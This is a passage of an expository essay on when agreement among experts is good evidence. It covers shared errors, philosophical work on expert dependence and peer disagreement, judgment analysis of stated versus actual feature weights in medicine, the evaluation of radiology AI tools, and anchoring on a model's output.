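However large the panel, experts with these shared errors cannot exceed 90 percent accuracy as a group. But a researcher who measured only agreement between experts would prefer them to independent experts. If yes and no answers are equally common, two experts who share errors agree 90.6 percent of the time (kappa 0.81), while two independent experts agree 74.5 percent of the time (kappa 0.49).

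Shared errors also make unanimity less informative. Three independent experts are unanimous in 62 percent of cases, and they are right in 99.5 percent of those. Three who share errors are unanimous in 86 percent of cases but right in only 88 percent of those. They are more reliable when they split two to one. The majority is then right 94 percent of the time, because a split rules out the cases that mislead everybody. If 50 such experts all gave the same answer, it would be right only about a third of the time. Fifty people who each make occasional mistakes of their own would rarely all be right at once, so it is more likely that the case misled them all.

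Real errors are seldom divided so neatly, but experts can still go wrong together because they read the same textbooks, look at the same test results and may see the same suggested answer before deciding. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that the theorem's two assumptions, competence and independence, are in fundamental tension. The example shows one form of this tension. The experts aren't competent on the misleading cases, where they are always wrong, and although each is competent across all cases together, their errors are then no longer independent.

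### When a second expert adds evidence

Someone outside a field usually can't check the experts' reasoning, so they have to decide whom to believe in some other way. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) considered five kinds of evidence a novice might use: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts on each side, credentials and similar appraisals, signs of bias, and track records. He thought track records might be the best of these, and that the number of experts on each side was less reliable evidence than it looks.

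His main example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A novice who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing from hearing it again from a thousand followers, even though each of them is exactly as reliable as the guru.

Goldman made the point precise with Bayes' rule. Suppose that expert X believes a claim. The strength of this evidence is the probability that X would believe the claim if it were true, divided by the probability that X would believe it if it were false. For an expert who is right 85 percent of the time either way, this likelihood ratio is 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. If expert Y also believes the claim, the ratio is multiplied by

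P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is true) / P(Y believes it, given that X does and it is false).

If Y follows X blindly, Y will agree with X whether the claim is true or false. The probability of agreement is 1 in both cases, so Y's agreement adds no evidence. Goldman pointed out that the same is true if Y follows X only 80 percent of the time, as long as that figure doesn't depend on whether X is right. He called such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

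Suppose the novice starts at even odds. X's opinion raises the probability of the claim to 85 percent, and the reflector's agreement leaves it there. If Y is just as accurate as X but makes separate errors, Y's agreement raises it to 97 percent. Y can also be useful without being fully independent. If Y listens to X's reasons, looks for flaws in them, and agrees with 90 percent of X's correct claims but only 60 percent of the incorrect ones, Y's agreement raises the probability to 89 percent.

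A small group of reliable people who think for themselves can outweigh a larger group. Goldman's example is that creationists would not become more credible than evolutionary scientists by outnumbering them. John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice who knows nothing about the links between experts may assume there are none. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field very often learn from the same person. A bias can also affect a whole field. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with only 5 percent of those with drug-company sponsors. If a patient's doctors had read mostly company-sponsored studies, their agreement about a drug would be weaker evidence than one would expect from the number of doctors.

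### Followers who choose well

The philosopher David Coady replied in *When experts disagree* (2006). He accepted that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea but rejected the principle that a follower's opinion never adds anything. Alves and Posselt explain in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas* that, for Coady, a follower may be a good judge of experts. People who can't forecast the weather may still know which forecasters tend to be right, so their reliance on one of them is evidence about that forecaster. Alexandra (2014), reviewing Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, finds this persuasive and applies it to climate science. Even if most climate scientists had taken their view of global warming from a few colleagues, they would be well placed to know which colleagues to trust.

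A simple example shows how much evidence such followers can add. Suppose that half the forecasters in a region are right 90 percent of the time, and the other half guess whether it will rain and are right 50 percent of the time. A forecaster picked at random is right 70 percent of the time. Now suppose a neighbor follows this forecaster and is twice as likely to follow a good forecaster as a bad one. The chance that the forecaster is good rises from one half to two thirds, and the chance that the forecast is right rises to 77 percent. If more neighbors independently chose to follow this forecaster, the chance that the forecast is right would rise further, but never above 90 percent, because followers don't correct a good forecaster's mistakes.

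The neighbor also meets Goldman's condition, because a wrong forecast is more likely to come from a bad forecaster, whom the neighbor is less likely to follow. So the two philosophers disagree less than they seem to. Careful followers add evidence only if the novice doesn't already know exactly how reliable the forecaster is. Coady also discusses information cascades, in which people copy the choices of those before them and ignore what they know themselves, so the agreement of many people may depend on the judgment of the first few.

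Experts' opinions can depend on one another even if no expert copies another. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, imagines one person who tells the sex of chickens from their head movements and millions who tell it from their strut. Both methods are right 90 percent of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If the one person judges a chicken female and the millions judge it male, the odds are about even, because the disagreement is between two equally reliable methods. Barnett concludes that one opinion depends completely on another if anyone who learned the second could predict the first with certainty.

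A typical expert panel is closer to this case than to the guru and the followers. Three radiologists who trained in the same department may apply the same rule to the same shadow on an X-ray, even if they never see one another's answers. You can't tell from agreement alone whether this is happening, because experts who are nearly always right also usually agree with one another.

### Consensus that comes from knowledge

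People can agree because they share a bias or a common opponent, or they can be right by luck. In 2013, the philosopher Boaz Miller argued that we should trust a consensus among researchers when knowledge is the best explanation for it, and he gave three conditions under which it is.

The researchers must share standards of evidence and mean the same things by their terms, which Miller calls social calibration. Otherwise they may agree only in words. Several different kinds of evidence must appear to support the conclusion, because one faulty method is then less likely to explain the agreement. The researchers must also come from varied social backgrounds, because a shared interest or prejudice is then less likely to explain it.

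The consensus that smoking causes lung cancer is evidence that it does, because it rests on population studies, animal experiments and changes in lung tissue, and researchers in many countries with different interests accept it. By contrast, cardiologists agree on the 200-millisecond rule for first-degree atrioventricular block mainly because they learned it as the definition of the condition. Their agreement doesn't show that patients just above the threshold are worse off than those just below it.

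Calibration also has a drawback, because the more closely experts follow one set of standards, the more likely they are to repeat any mistake in it. The lawyers who wrote guidelines together over four rounds became better calibrated but less independent. This is one reason to want diversity as well as calibration. *Value of independence between experts* makes the related argument that groups that bring a greater range of critical viewpoints to a hypothesis are less likely to accept a false one. On this view, agreement among a cardiologist, an epidemiologist and a nurse is better evidence than agreement among three cardiologists, as long as each person knows enough to judge the question.

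### Two equally qualified experts who disagree

Philosophers have argued at length over what epistemic peers, people equally well placed to judge a question, should believe after they find that they disagree. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2006) defends the "equal weight view", on which you should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own.

Suppose that you and a friend, whom you consider an equally good judge, watch a close horse race. You think horse A won, and your friend thinks horse B did. Elga argues that you should now be 50 percent confident that you are right. If you could reasonably be 70 percent confident, you could be 70 percent confident every time the two of you disagreed. After a long series of races, you would conclude that you were much the better judge without ever having been told who won, which Elga considers absurd.

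The weights need not be equal if something about the situation favors one side. If you knew beforehand that your friend can't think straight in hot weather, you should trust yourself more on a hot day. You can also trust yourself more if you work out your share of a modest restaurant bill as $28 and your friend says $280. Before doing the sum, you would have expected that if your friend's answer looked absurd to you, the mistake was probably your friend's.

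Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, also argues for losing confidence when equally reliable people disagree. In his best-known example, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic calculate their shares of a bill and get $43 and $45. Each should become much less confident, including the one who is right. Christensen also defends a principle called Independence, which requires you to judge whether the other person has made a mistake without relying on your own reasoning about the disputed question. *From Independence to Conciliationism* explains that the principle is meant to prevent circular reasoning, such as dismissing your friend's answer as wrong because you assume yours is correct.

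In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly objects that the equal weight view leaves out the evidence that the peers were judging. If one peer is 70 percent confident in a hypothesis and the other is 30 percent confident, the view requires both to move to 50 percent, regardless of which one read the evidence correctly. Kelly finds it strange that the two opinions should completely determine the result, with no weight given to the facts behind them, since an opinion, like a strip of litmus paper, is useful as evidence only so far as it reliably indicates the truth.

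Kelly thinks that even a person who is right should take other people's judgments into account. In another of his examples, a mathematician proves a conjecture, but one colleague after another checks the proof independently and finds it unsound. The mathematician should become less certain of the proof, even though it is correct. On his "total evidence view", what it is reasonable to believe depends on both the original evidence and the conclusions other people drew from it.

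Most of this debate is about what the people who disagree should believe. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, sets out the case that two experts who think they are equally likely to be wrong should withhold belief, since neither has a reason to prefer their own view. A patient whose two surgeons disagree is in a simpler position. If the patient knows only that the surgeons are equally qualified and disagree, Elga and Christensen would give each surgeon even odds of being right. Kelly agrees, because he gives opinions equal weight when they are the only evidence.

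The views differ if the patient can evaluate some of the evidence that the surgeons disagree about. Elga and Christensen would look for a reason to prefer one surgeon that doesn't depend on the disputed question, such as the other surgeon's sleepless night. Kelly would also let the patient use the evidence directly, so a patient who could see that the scan clearly favored surgery would have more reason to believe the surgeon who recommended it.

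Researchers who use two experts' labels as a reference standard are often in the patient's position. If two equally qualified experts disagree about a case that the researchers can't judge themselves, none of the three views supports treating either label as correct. The researchers should mark the case as undecided or look for evidence that doesn't come from either expert, such as a biopsy.

### Can agreement identify the experts?

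The philosophical examples begin with people we already consider equally reliable, but a hospital assembling a panel may not know how reliable anyone is. The psychologist Hillel Einhorn proposed in 1974 that experts should agree with one another. If a case has only one right answer, two people who give different answers can't both be right. He also held that experts should give the same answer when they see a case again, and pick out and weigh the clues in similar ways.

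Einhorn presented these as necessary conditions for expertise, but disagreement doesn't show who lacks it. One excellent diagnostician on a panel with four poor ones would disagree with all of them, and a researcher who removed the odd one out would lose the only expert. Requiring agreement also assumes that the question has one right answer, which may not be true of a dispute like the three psychiatrists' over what an AI should tell its users about its limits.

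David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed a different measure, which works with one judge at a time and doesn't need a known right answer. They reasoned that an expert should be able to tell different cases apart and should judge the same case in the same way each time. Their index is

discrimination / inconsistency.

One way to calculate it is to have each judge score every case several times. Discrimination is the variance of the judge's average scores across cases, multiplied by the number of times the judge scored each case. Inconsistency is the average variance among repeated scores for the same case. In the invented example below, three doctors each grade three patients twice, on a scale from 1 (mildly ill) to 10 (gravely ill).

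| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 2, 3 | 5, 6 | 8, 9 | 36 |
| Doctor B | 5, 6 | 6, 5 | 6, 7 | 1.3 |
| Doctor C | 8, 9 | 5, 6 | 2, 3 | 36 |

Doctor A's averages are 2.5, 5.5 and 8.5, which have a variance of 9, so discrimination is 18. Each pair of grades has a variance of 0.5, so the index is 18/0.5, or 36. Doctor B is just as consistent but hardly distinguishes between the patients. The index improves on a simple test of consistency, which a doctor could pass by giving everyone a 5.

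But Doctor C, who puts the patients in the opposite order to A, also scores 36. If patient 3 really is the sickest, C's grades are dangerously wrong, and the index doesn't show it. If C had trained a whole department, its doctors could all grade this way and would also pass Einhorn's test of agreement. The index can help in choosing a panel by ruling out people whose judgments are mostly noise, but checking whether the remaining judgments are correct still requires finding out what happened to the patients.

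Even respected specialists' judgments can fail to predict outcomes. In a 1972 study by Einhorn, pathologists rated how severe Hodgkin's disease looked in biopsies, and their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived.

### Where reliable judgment comes from

If nobody can check a panel against outcomes, the next best test is whether its members had a fair chance to learn. Kahneman, who co-wrote *Noise*, spent much of his career studying errors of judgment. Gary Klein studied people such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions under pressure without being able to explain how. In a joint article published in 2009, the two set out to find where they disagreed and found that they mostly agreed.

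They concluded that an intuitive judgment deserves trust if the environment is regular enough that some clues reliably go with some outcomes, and if the person has practiced there for a long time with feedback prompt and clear enough to learn from. They warned against relying on how confident people feel, because people can be very confident even in an environment where nobody could have learned anything.

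Weather forecasters meet both conditions when they make short-term forecasts. Rain follows physical laws, so today's pressure, humidity and wind help predict whether it will rain tomorrow. Forecasters find out within a day whether they were right, and they get this feedback hundreds of times a year.

People who try to pick winning stocks also get plenty of feedback, since prices change every second, but they lack a regular environment. If a public sign reliably meant that a share price was about to rise, traders would buy at once and push the price up, and the sign would stop working. A stock picker can therefore practice for thirty years and learn very little about which shares will do best.

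Agreement means different things among weather forecasters and stock pickers. Each forecaster is competent, so when several predict rain, the main worry is that they all consulted the same computer model. Each stock picker's opinion is little better than a coin toss, so agreement among several would be weak evidence even if they were completely independent. They are also unlikely to be independent, and may agree only because they share a theory that was popular that year.

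Many medical tasks are regular enough to learn, but doctors get poor feedback on them. A radiologist who reads a scan as clear may never hear that another hospital found a tumor a year later. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a doctor famous for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues with unwashed hands and so infected them. The doctors in the pneumonia study faced a milder version of this problem. If a child recovers after a transfer to intensive care, the doctor who ordered it can't know whether the child would have recovered anyway.

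Kahneman and Klein also stressed that someone can be skilled at one part of a job and not at another. A psychiatrist may be very good at sensing how a patient will react to a remark, because the reaction comes at once, but much worse at predicting how that patient will be doing in five years. Evidence that a panel is good at one task therefore doesn't necessarily apply to the question researchers ask it.

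### The conditions for trusting agreement

Agreement supports an answer to the extent that the experts would have been less likely to agree on it if it were wrong. In the opening example, one expert's "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 5.7. Three yeses have a combined ratio of 182 if the experts' errors are independent, but only 7.6 if all three are wrong together on a tenth of cases. A researcher can't determine which ratio applies from the panel's size and kappa alone.

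Agreement among experts is evidence that they are right only if the question has a right answer that doesn't depend on their own definitions or values, and they all understood it the same way. They must also be better than chance at this kind of question. Checking their answers against outcomes can confirm that they are, and a regular environment with good feedback makes it more likely. Their errors must be at least partly independent, so they need to answer without seeing one another's judgments or the model's output. Their training, methods and evidence must also vary enough that one fault wouldn't mislead them all.

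Experts are especially unlikely to get good feedback on their feature rankings. A cardiologist often learns whether a patient went on to have a heart attack, but no patient's outcome shows how much smoking contributed compared with blood pressure. Cardiologists who agree on which matters more have probably learned it from the same large studies. Those studies may well be right, and, as Coady would point out, many cardiologists' trust in them is some evidence that they are. But ten cardiologists who cite one study provide little more evidence than the study itself, so a researcher checking a model's ranking would learn more from reading the study than from asking an eleventh cardiologist.

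## Can experts say which features they rely on?

When the pediatricians in the pneumonia study scored the importance of each feature, their scores could have meant two things. A doctor who gave low oxygen a high score might have meant that children with low oxygen are in more danger, or that they usually send such children to intensive care because of it. A score can be accurate in one sense and not the other. For example, a doctor may know that heart disease raises the risk and still give it no weight on a busy night.

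An expert can give an inaccurate account of how they made a decision, much as an explanation can give an inaccurate account of how a model works. Psychologists have studied how often this happens since at least the 1960s, mostly by comparing what people say they rely on with what their decisions show they rely on.

### Recovering the weights from decisions

The standard method is judgment analysis. A researcher writes a set of cases that differ in a few known features, and an expert judges each one. The researcher then uses regression to find the feature weights that best predict the expert's judgments. Finally, the expert states how much each feature counted, and the researcher compares the stated weights with those from the regression.

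In the invented example below, a doctor rates how likely eight children with pneumonia are to need intensive care, from 0 to 100.

| | No heart disease | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|
| Normal oxygen, no high fever | 5 | 15 |
| High fever only | 35 | 25 |
| Low oxygen only | 55 | 45 |
| Low oxygen and high fever | 65 | 75 |

The four children with low oxygen have an average rating of 60 and the other four average 20, so low oxygen adds 40 points. High fever adds 20 points, since the average is 50 with it and 30 without. Heart disease adds nothing, since the average is 40 either way. A regression would give the same three figures, because every combination of features appears exactly once. As shares of the total, the doctor's weights are 67 percent for oxygen, 33 percent for fever and 0 for heart disease.

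But when the researcher asks the doctor to divide 100 points among the three features, the doctor gives 50 to oxygen, 35 to heart disease and 15 to fever.

### The lens model

To find out which set of weights is better, the researcher needs to know what happens to such children. The psychologist Egon Brunswik compared judgment to looking through a lens. A doctor cannot see directly whether a child will need intensive care, and so judges from features related to that outcome. The features' links to the outcome are on one side of the lens, and their links to the judgment are on the other. *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*, a study of nurses, applies this idea by comparing each feature's correlation with the nurses' judgments to its correlation with the outcome.

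Suppose hospital records show that low oxygen raises the chance of intensive care by 30 percentage points, heart disease raises it by 15, and high fever makes no difference.

| Feature | Weight in the doctor's ratings | Weight the doctor states | Weight that predicts the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low oxygen | 67% | 50% | 67% |
| High fever | 33% | 15% | 0% |
| Heart disease | 0% | 35% | 33% |

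The doctor's stated weights rank the features correctly, but the doctor's ratings of patients don't match those weights. A model that had learned the real risks would rank the features in the same order as the doctor, but its ratings of patients would often differ from the doctor's.

The lens model also has a formula for accuracy, meaning the correlation between judgments and outcomes. In its simple form, which leaves out anything the weights don't capture, it is

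accuracy = match between the weights × consistency of the judge × predictability of the outcome.

In the example, ratings calculated from the doctor's recovered weights correlate with the real risks at 0.80. The doctor applies these weights with near-perfect consistency (0.98), and predictability is 1 because the risks are averages for each type of child, so accuracy is 0.78. If the doctor had consistently followed the stated weights, accuracy would have been 0.96. Both accuracies would be lower for individual children, whose outcomes also depend on luck.

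In *Clinical judgement analysis*, Kirwan, Chaput De Saintonge and colleagues found that some rheumatologists applied their own weights so inconsistently that they disagreed with colleagues whose weights were similar. Comparing only their decisions would have exaggerated how differently they thought about the disease.

The weights also depend on what the expert is asked to judge. In *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability* (Dwyer, MacNeela and colleagues, 2018), 28 general practitioners (GPs) in Ireland read 34 versions of a case of chronic back pain that differed in five features. They rated how severe each case was now and how likely the patient was to become disabled. Half of the GPs gave current pain the most weight when judging severity, but only four did when judging future disability. No GP gave the patient's motivation the most weight for severity, but 11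 did for disability. A researcher who asks doctors what is "important in back pain" can't tell whether the answer describes how they judge severity or how they judge future disability.

### What doctors say and what they do

In 1971, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed the early research on stated and recovered weights. The studies repeatedly found that people overestimated how much they relied on minor features and underestimated how much they relied on a few major ones. Three features usually accounted for more than 80 percent of the predictable variation in a person's judgments.

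A study of British GPs found the same pattern. In *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies* (1995), Evans, Harries and colleagues gave 35 GPs from the Plymouth area 13 features of each of 130 imaginary patients with raised cholesterol. The doctors marked how likely they would be to prescribe each patient a cholesterol-lowering drug. Right afterward, they rated from 0 to 10 how much each feature had influenced them. The table gives the results for some features.

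| Feature | Doctors who said it influenced them (of 34) | Doctors whose ratings it detectably influenced (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol level | 34 | 31 |
| High blood pressure | 32 | 8 |
| Diabetes | 31 | 22 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 |
| Smoking | 30 | 14 |
| Signs of hardened arteries | 28 | 6 |
| Patient's attitude to treatment | 27 | 16 |
| Patient's personality | 14 | 2 |

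On average, the doctors said that about ten of the 13 features had influenced them, but only about four had a detectable effect. Their denials were more reliable. If a doctor said a feature had made no difference, it usually hadn't.

Evans and colleagues think the doctors knew that family history and blood pressure mattered but could not weigh so many factors at once. If so, the doctors' stated weights were partly a summary of what they had learned about heart disease. A developer might reasonably want that knowledge when checking a model, but it doesn't show how experienced doctors decide.

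Another difficulty is that two doctors could give smoking the same importance score even if it made one more likely to treat a patient and the other less likely. Nineteen doctors said they were less likely to treat smokers, and 11 said they were more likely to. Some of the 19 thought it was a waste to lower the cholesterol of someone who went on smoking, and some wanted to withhold the drug until the patient quit.

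Beckstead, Pezzo and colleagues (2014), in *Physicians' tacit and stated policies for determining patient benefit*, studied referrals to cardiac rehabilitation, a recovery program for heart patients. About one in three physicians seemed unaware of a bias in their own judgments. The physicians also agreed more in how they described their judgments than in how they made them. Perhaps they had learned the same account of good practice but did not all follow it. High agreement among experts' feature rankings may therefore overstate how similarly they treat patients.

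Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the broadest claim about such failures in a 1977 article, arguing that people often can't observe the causes of their own choices and instead give reasons that seem plausible. In one of their experiments, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when asked. The encyclopedia article *Introspection illusion* lists conditions that Nisbett and Wilson thought affected the accuracy of people's explanations, including how noticeable the cause was and how long ago the event happened.

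The experiment may show less than it seems to. Shoppers may have looked at the stockings from left to right and kept the last pair because it was no worse than the others. Position would then have affected their choice without being a reason for it. Experts also rarely choose between identical things. Still, cardiologists learn a long list of plausible reasons in medical school, so they can always give one, whether or not they relied on it.

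### How much of the gap comes from the measurement

Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that these studies compare two estimates of a person's weights, one from the regression and one from the person's own attempt to put them into numbers. Either estimate can be wrong, so a gap between them doesn't have to mean that the person lacks insight.

In the Plymouth study, if the 13 features explained half of the variation in a doctor's ratings, a weight had to be at least about 0.13 to be statistically significant. Some doctors may therefore have used family history a little without the test detecting it. This can't explain the whole gap, though, because the median doctor gave family history a 7 and cholesterol a 9, while the average recovered weights were 0.06 for family history and 0.38 for cholesterol.

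A recovered weight also depends on which cases the researcher chooses. If every patient had almost the same cholesterol level, cholesterol would explain little of the variation in the ratings, even for a doctor who relied on it alone. The effects of features that go together in real patients are also hard to separate. Evans and colleagues avoided this problem by generating the features almost independently of one another, although this made the patients less realistic. The study of nurses used real cases, and its features were so closely related that their relative importance was hard to analyze.

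Regression usually assumes that people add up weighted features, but many don't. A nurse might look at a child's temperature only if the oxygen level is normal. Fever then matters a lot in some cases and not at all in others, so any single weight the nurse states will be wrong, and the weight recovered by regression will be an average that doesn't describe any actual decision. *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use*, a plan for a study of physicians, likewise notes that a regression can predict judgments accurately without showing what the physician was thinking.

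The stated weights have problems too, because people are not used to expressing a habit as a number. In a 1989 study and in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (1992), Reilly and Doherty gave students the easier task of picking out their own recovered weights from several sets. Many succeeded, although research of this kind had generally found that people state their weights poorly. Some of the apparent lack of insight was probably difficulty in producing numbers.

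The result is less clear for doctors. In the first part of *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), 32 British GPs tried to pick out their own weights from a collection that included their colleagues'. They were no better at recognizing the weights they had stated than the ones the researchers had recovered by regression. So a doctor's failure to recognize the regression weights doesn't show that the regression is wrong, since the same doctor may also fail to recognize the weights they stated.

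In the second part, the researchers recorded which information 30 GPs chose to look at while deciding whether to prescribe. The pattern resembled the GPs' own ratings of influence but not the recovered weights. Perhaps the GPs knew what they had paid attention to and assumed that it had affected their decisions. A doctor who always asks about family history would then rate it as influential even if the answer never changed the prescription.

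The strongest evidence that people do have insight into which features they rely on comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). In each of three studies, about 300 people made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two movies. The options differed in nine features, such as home size or plot quality. Afterward, participants reported how much weight they had given each feature. The correlation between these stated weights and the weights inferred from their choices averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of movies. Given a description of the home-rental task, 147 decision scientists predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average.

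Morris and colleagues attribute part of the difference from older findings to better methods. Research in the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everyone weighs and adds all the features, but only 40 percent of Morris and colleagues' participants did so. The others used shortcuts, such as basing the decision on a single feature. About half of the participants in the home studies used a single feature, which makes their weights easy to report. The average correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 when these participants were excluded.

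To check whether people were inferring the weights from their own choices, the researchers showed the choices to other people and paid them to work out the weights. These observers did worse, with average correlations 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for movies, so the people who made the choices evidently knew something that the choices alone didn't reveal.

These results weaken the claim that people generally don't know their own reasons. They apply only partly to doctors, because the participants were members of the public reporting their own tastes right after a task in which they had been told to watch how they chose. Unlike these participants, who had not been taught how much a large kitchen should matter, doctors have learned which features should matter and can easily confuse that knowledge with a memory of which features they used.

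### What a list of features leaves out

Even an expert with perfect insight can rank only the listed features, and some of what experts do is hard to list. In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) distinguish know-what, the answers experts give, from know-how, the practices they use to reach them. They spent 11 months in the radiology department of a large US hospital as it evaluated five AI tools. They observed 31 meetings, conducted 22 interviews, and followed 23 managers, most of whom also worked as radiologists.

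All five tools had impressive performance figures. Most were AUCs, but the brain tumor figures measured how closely the tool's outlines matched the experts'.

| Tool | Reported accuracy | Source of the right answers | Hospital's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining brain tumors | 0.79 to 0.91 | Experts' outlines, revised by a neuroradiologist | Explore further |
| Estimating bone age | 0.99 | Average of three pediatric radiologists | Explore further |
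| Sorting urgent chest X-rays | 0.85 to 0.97 | Diagnoses by four radiologists | Explore further |
| Finding cancer in mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsies | Unclear |
| Classifying lumps on breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsies, or a doctor's diagnosis a year later | Unclear |

The hospital then tested each tool against its own experts, and the results were disappointing for all five. One manager called the brain-tumor outlines "atrocious". To find out why, the managers began to ask how the experts behind the reported figures had reached their answers.

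The mammogram tool had the clearest problem. The radiologists who read images for its developers saw only the patient's current mammogram, because the developers wanted them to have the same information as the tool. Radiologists normally compare a new mammogram with earlier ones, and Lebovitz and colleagues write that the profession regards failing to do so as malpractice. One manager said this arrangement was "not even close to real practice".

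Lebovitz and colleagues describe these readings as the tool's labels, but in their own summary they give biopsies as the source of its correct answers. The readings may instead have been the human baseline that the tool reportedly beat by 0.11. If so, the tool beat radiologists who lacked information they would normally use.

A ranking of the features visible in one mammogram can't include changes since the last one. A radiologist who relies on such changes has to leave them out or assign their importance to another feature. Judgment analysis has the same limitation, because the researcher decides what the cases contain.

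The study doesn't measure how much the earlier images or other parts of know-how improve accuracy, and most of the people praising know-how were radiologists. They also acknowledged their limits. One manager said their usual way of measuring brain tumors was so poor that almost anything would be better, which is partly why the hospital kept exploring the brain tumor tool. The two breast tools stalled even though their developers had used biopsies. In the hospital's own test of the mammogram tool, a single radiologist supplied the answers treated as correct, and when the tool and the radiologist disagreed, each was sometimes wrong.

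### Four ways of asking

Researchers can get a feature ranking from experts by asking them to rate each feature, put all the features in order, compare them in pairs, or respond to concrete cases. The same expert can produce a different ranking with each method.

A rating scale is quick, but many features end up with nearly the same score. *Physicians' perceptions, reported experience, and perceived structural barriers to shared decision-making* reports a survey of 542 physicians in South Korea. When asked what was important in their own decisions, the physicians rated their own views 4.68 on average, apparently out of 5, and their patients' views 4.64. With a five-point scale and 41 features, as in the pneumonia study, each physician must give the same score to at least nine features. Any ranking of those tied features is arbitrary, and so is the choice of which ones make the top ten.

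Ranking the features from first to last removes the ties but forces experts to make distinctions they may not believe in. It also hides how much more they rely on one feature than another. An expert who weights three features at 90, 6 and 4 percent would give the same ranking as one who weights them at 35, 33 and 32 percent, though the first relies almost entirely on one feature and the second relies on all three.

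In a pairwise comparison, the expert says which of two features matters more. Alexander and Mortveit (2026) propose using any of these formats to help a statistical model choose its features, in *A Mathematical Optimization Approach for Expert-Informed Bayesian Best Subset Selection*, but have not yet published results. By their count, ranking p features takes p − 1 decisions, and comparing them in pairs takes up to p(p − 1)/2. For the pneumonia model, which has 41 features, that is 40 decisions for ranking and up to 820 for pairs. The difference in effort is smaller, because each ranking decision means picking the most important feature from all those that remain.

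Comparing features in pairs also has some advantages over ranking them. Experts can skip a pair if they have no opinion, and their answers can reveal contradictions that a ranking would hide, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Such a contradiction may be a sign that the expert has no settled order. Alexander and Mortveit score each feature by the share of its comparisons that it wins. This score can mislead if experts skip many pairs, because a feature compared only with trivial ones can win every time.

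Of the four methods, only judging concrete cases shows what experts do without asking them to describe it, but it also takes the most work. Dwyer and colleagues cite advice to use at least five cases per feature, but no more than about 60 cases and six features in one study. The pneumonia model's 41 features would need at least 205 cases. Researchers therefore have to choose a few features, and the choice affects the result. *Relative importance and interactions of factors influencing low-value care provision*, a survey of Swedish doctors, left out factors that would have dominated every decision, such as harm to the patient. *Patient factors that influence clinicians' decision making in self-management support* adds that written cases present each factor more explicitly than real consultations do, so doctors may use a factor on paper that they would miss in the clinic.

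The form of the answer can also change how much weight people give each feature. The psychologist Amos Tversky described a large body of evidence that people answer systematically differently when a question is asked in ways that should be equivalent. He suggested that a feature counts for more when it resembles the form of the answer. For example, people give more weight to the size of the prize when they put a dollar price on a gamble than when they choose between two gambles. Similarly, a doctor who has to answer with a percentage might give more weight to features that are percentages, such as oxygen saturation.

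Experts may find it easier to state weights if they can see the consequences. In a pilot study, *Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency* (Kleinerman, Benrimoh and colleagues, 2026), 22 physicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. In one condition, they used sliders to set the importance of recovery and three side effects, and the program reordered five drugs in response. With the sliders, they changed their initial choice in 33 percent of cases, compared with 26 percent when they saw only the predicted probabilities and 16 percent when a panel had fixed the weights. Each condition had fewer than 20 recorded choices, so these differences amount to one to three decisions. The study also didn't test whether the weights matched how the physicians normally prescribe.

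When researchers question experts to check a model, the wording matters as much as the format. An expert can use clinical knowledge to answer "How much does low oxygen raise this child's risk of intensive care within 24 hours?", and researchers can compare the answer with records. Answering "How much did low oxygen affect your decision?" takes self-insight, and the expert's decisions on concrete cases are better evidence of that effect. Researchers can also have clinicians rate the risk of whole groups of patients, so that nobody has to assign a weight to a feature.

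## What do anchoring and exposure to the model do to expert judgments?

An expert's answer can also depend on what the expert saw just before giving it. Anchoring is the tendency for a later judgment to shift toward a value or answer seen first. If doctors see a model's output before giving their own judgment, some of their agreement with the model may result from having seen that output.

Tversky and Kahneman described anchoring in 1974. In their best-known experiment, a seemingly random wheel of fortune stopped at either 10 or 65. People said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. As Mussweiler, Englich and Strack recount in *Anchoring effect*, the average estimate was 25 percent among those who saw 10 and 45 percent among those who saw 65.

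The anchoring index is the difference between the average estimates divided by the difference between the anchors. Here it is 20/55, or 36 percent. The index would be 0 if people ignored the anchor and 100 percent if they repeated it.

### Experts and irrelevant numbers

Anchoring affects experts even when they work in their own field. In 1987, Northcraft and Neale gave real-estate agents a ten-page booklet about a house and asked them to value it. The booklets differed in the listing price, which was above the house's appraised value for some agents and below it for others ($83,900 or $65,900, for example). The agents who saw the higher price gave higher valuations. A Learning Day's *On Anchoring Effects in Negotiations* (2012), which summarizes Kahneman's account of the experiment, gives an anchoring index of 41 percent for the agents and 48 percent for business students. With an index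 of 41 percent, an $18,000 difference in listing price moves the valuation by about $7,400. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents insisted that it hadn't. A later field experiment, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, found a larger index for agents, 67 percent.

However, a listing price carries some information, since the seller may know something about the house that isn't in the booklet. The agents may have been right to give it some weight, even if they didn't realize they were doing so. To rule out this possibility, researchers need an anchor that carries no information.

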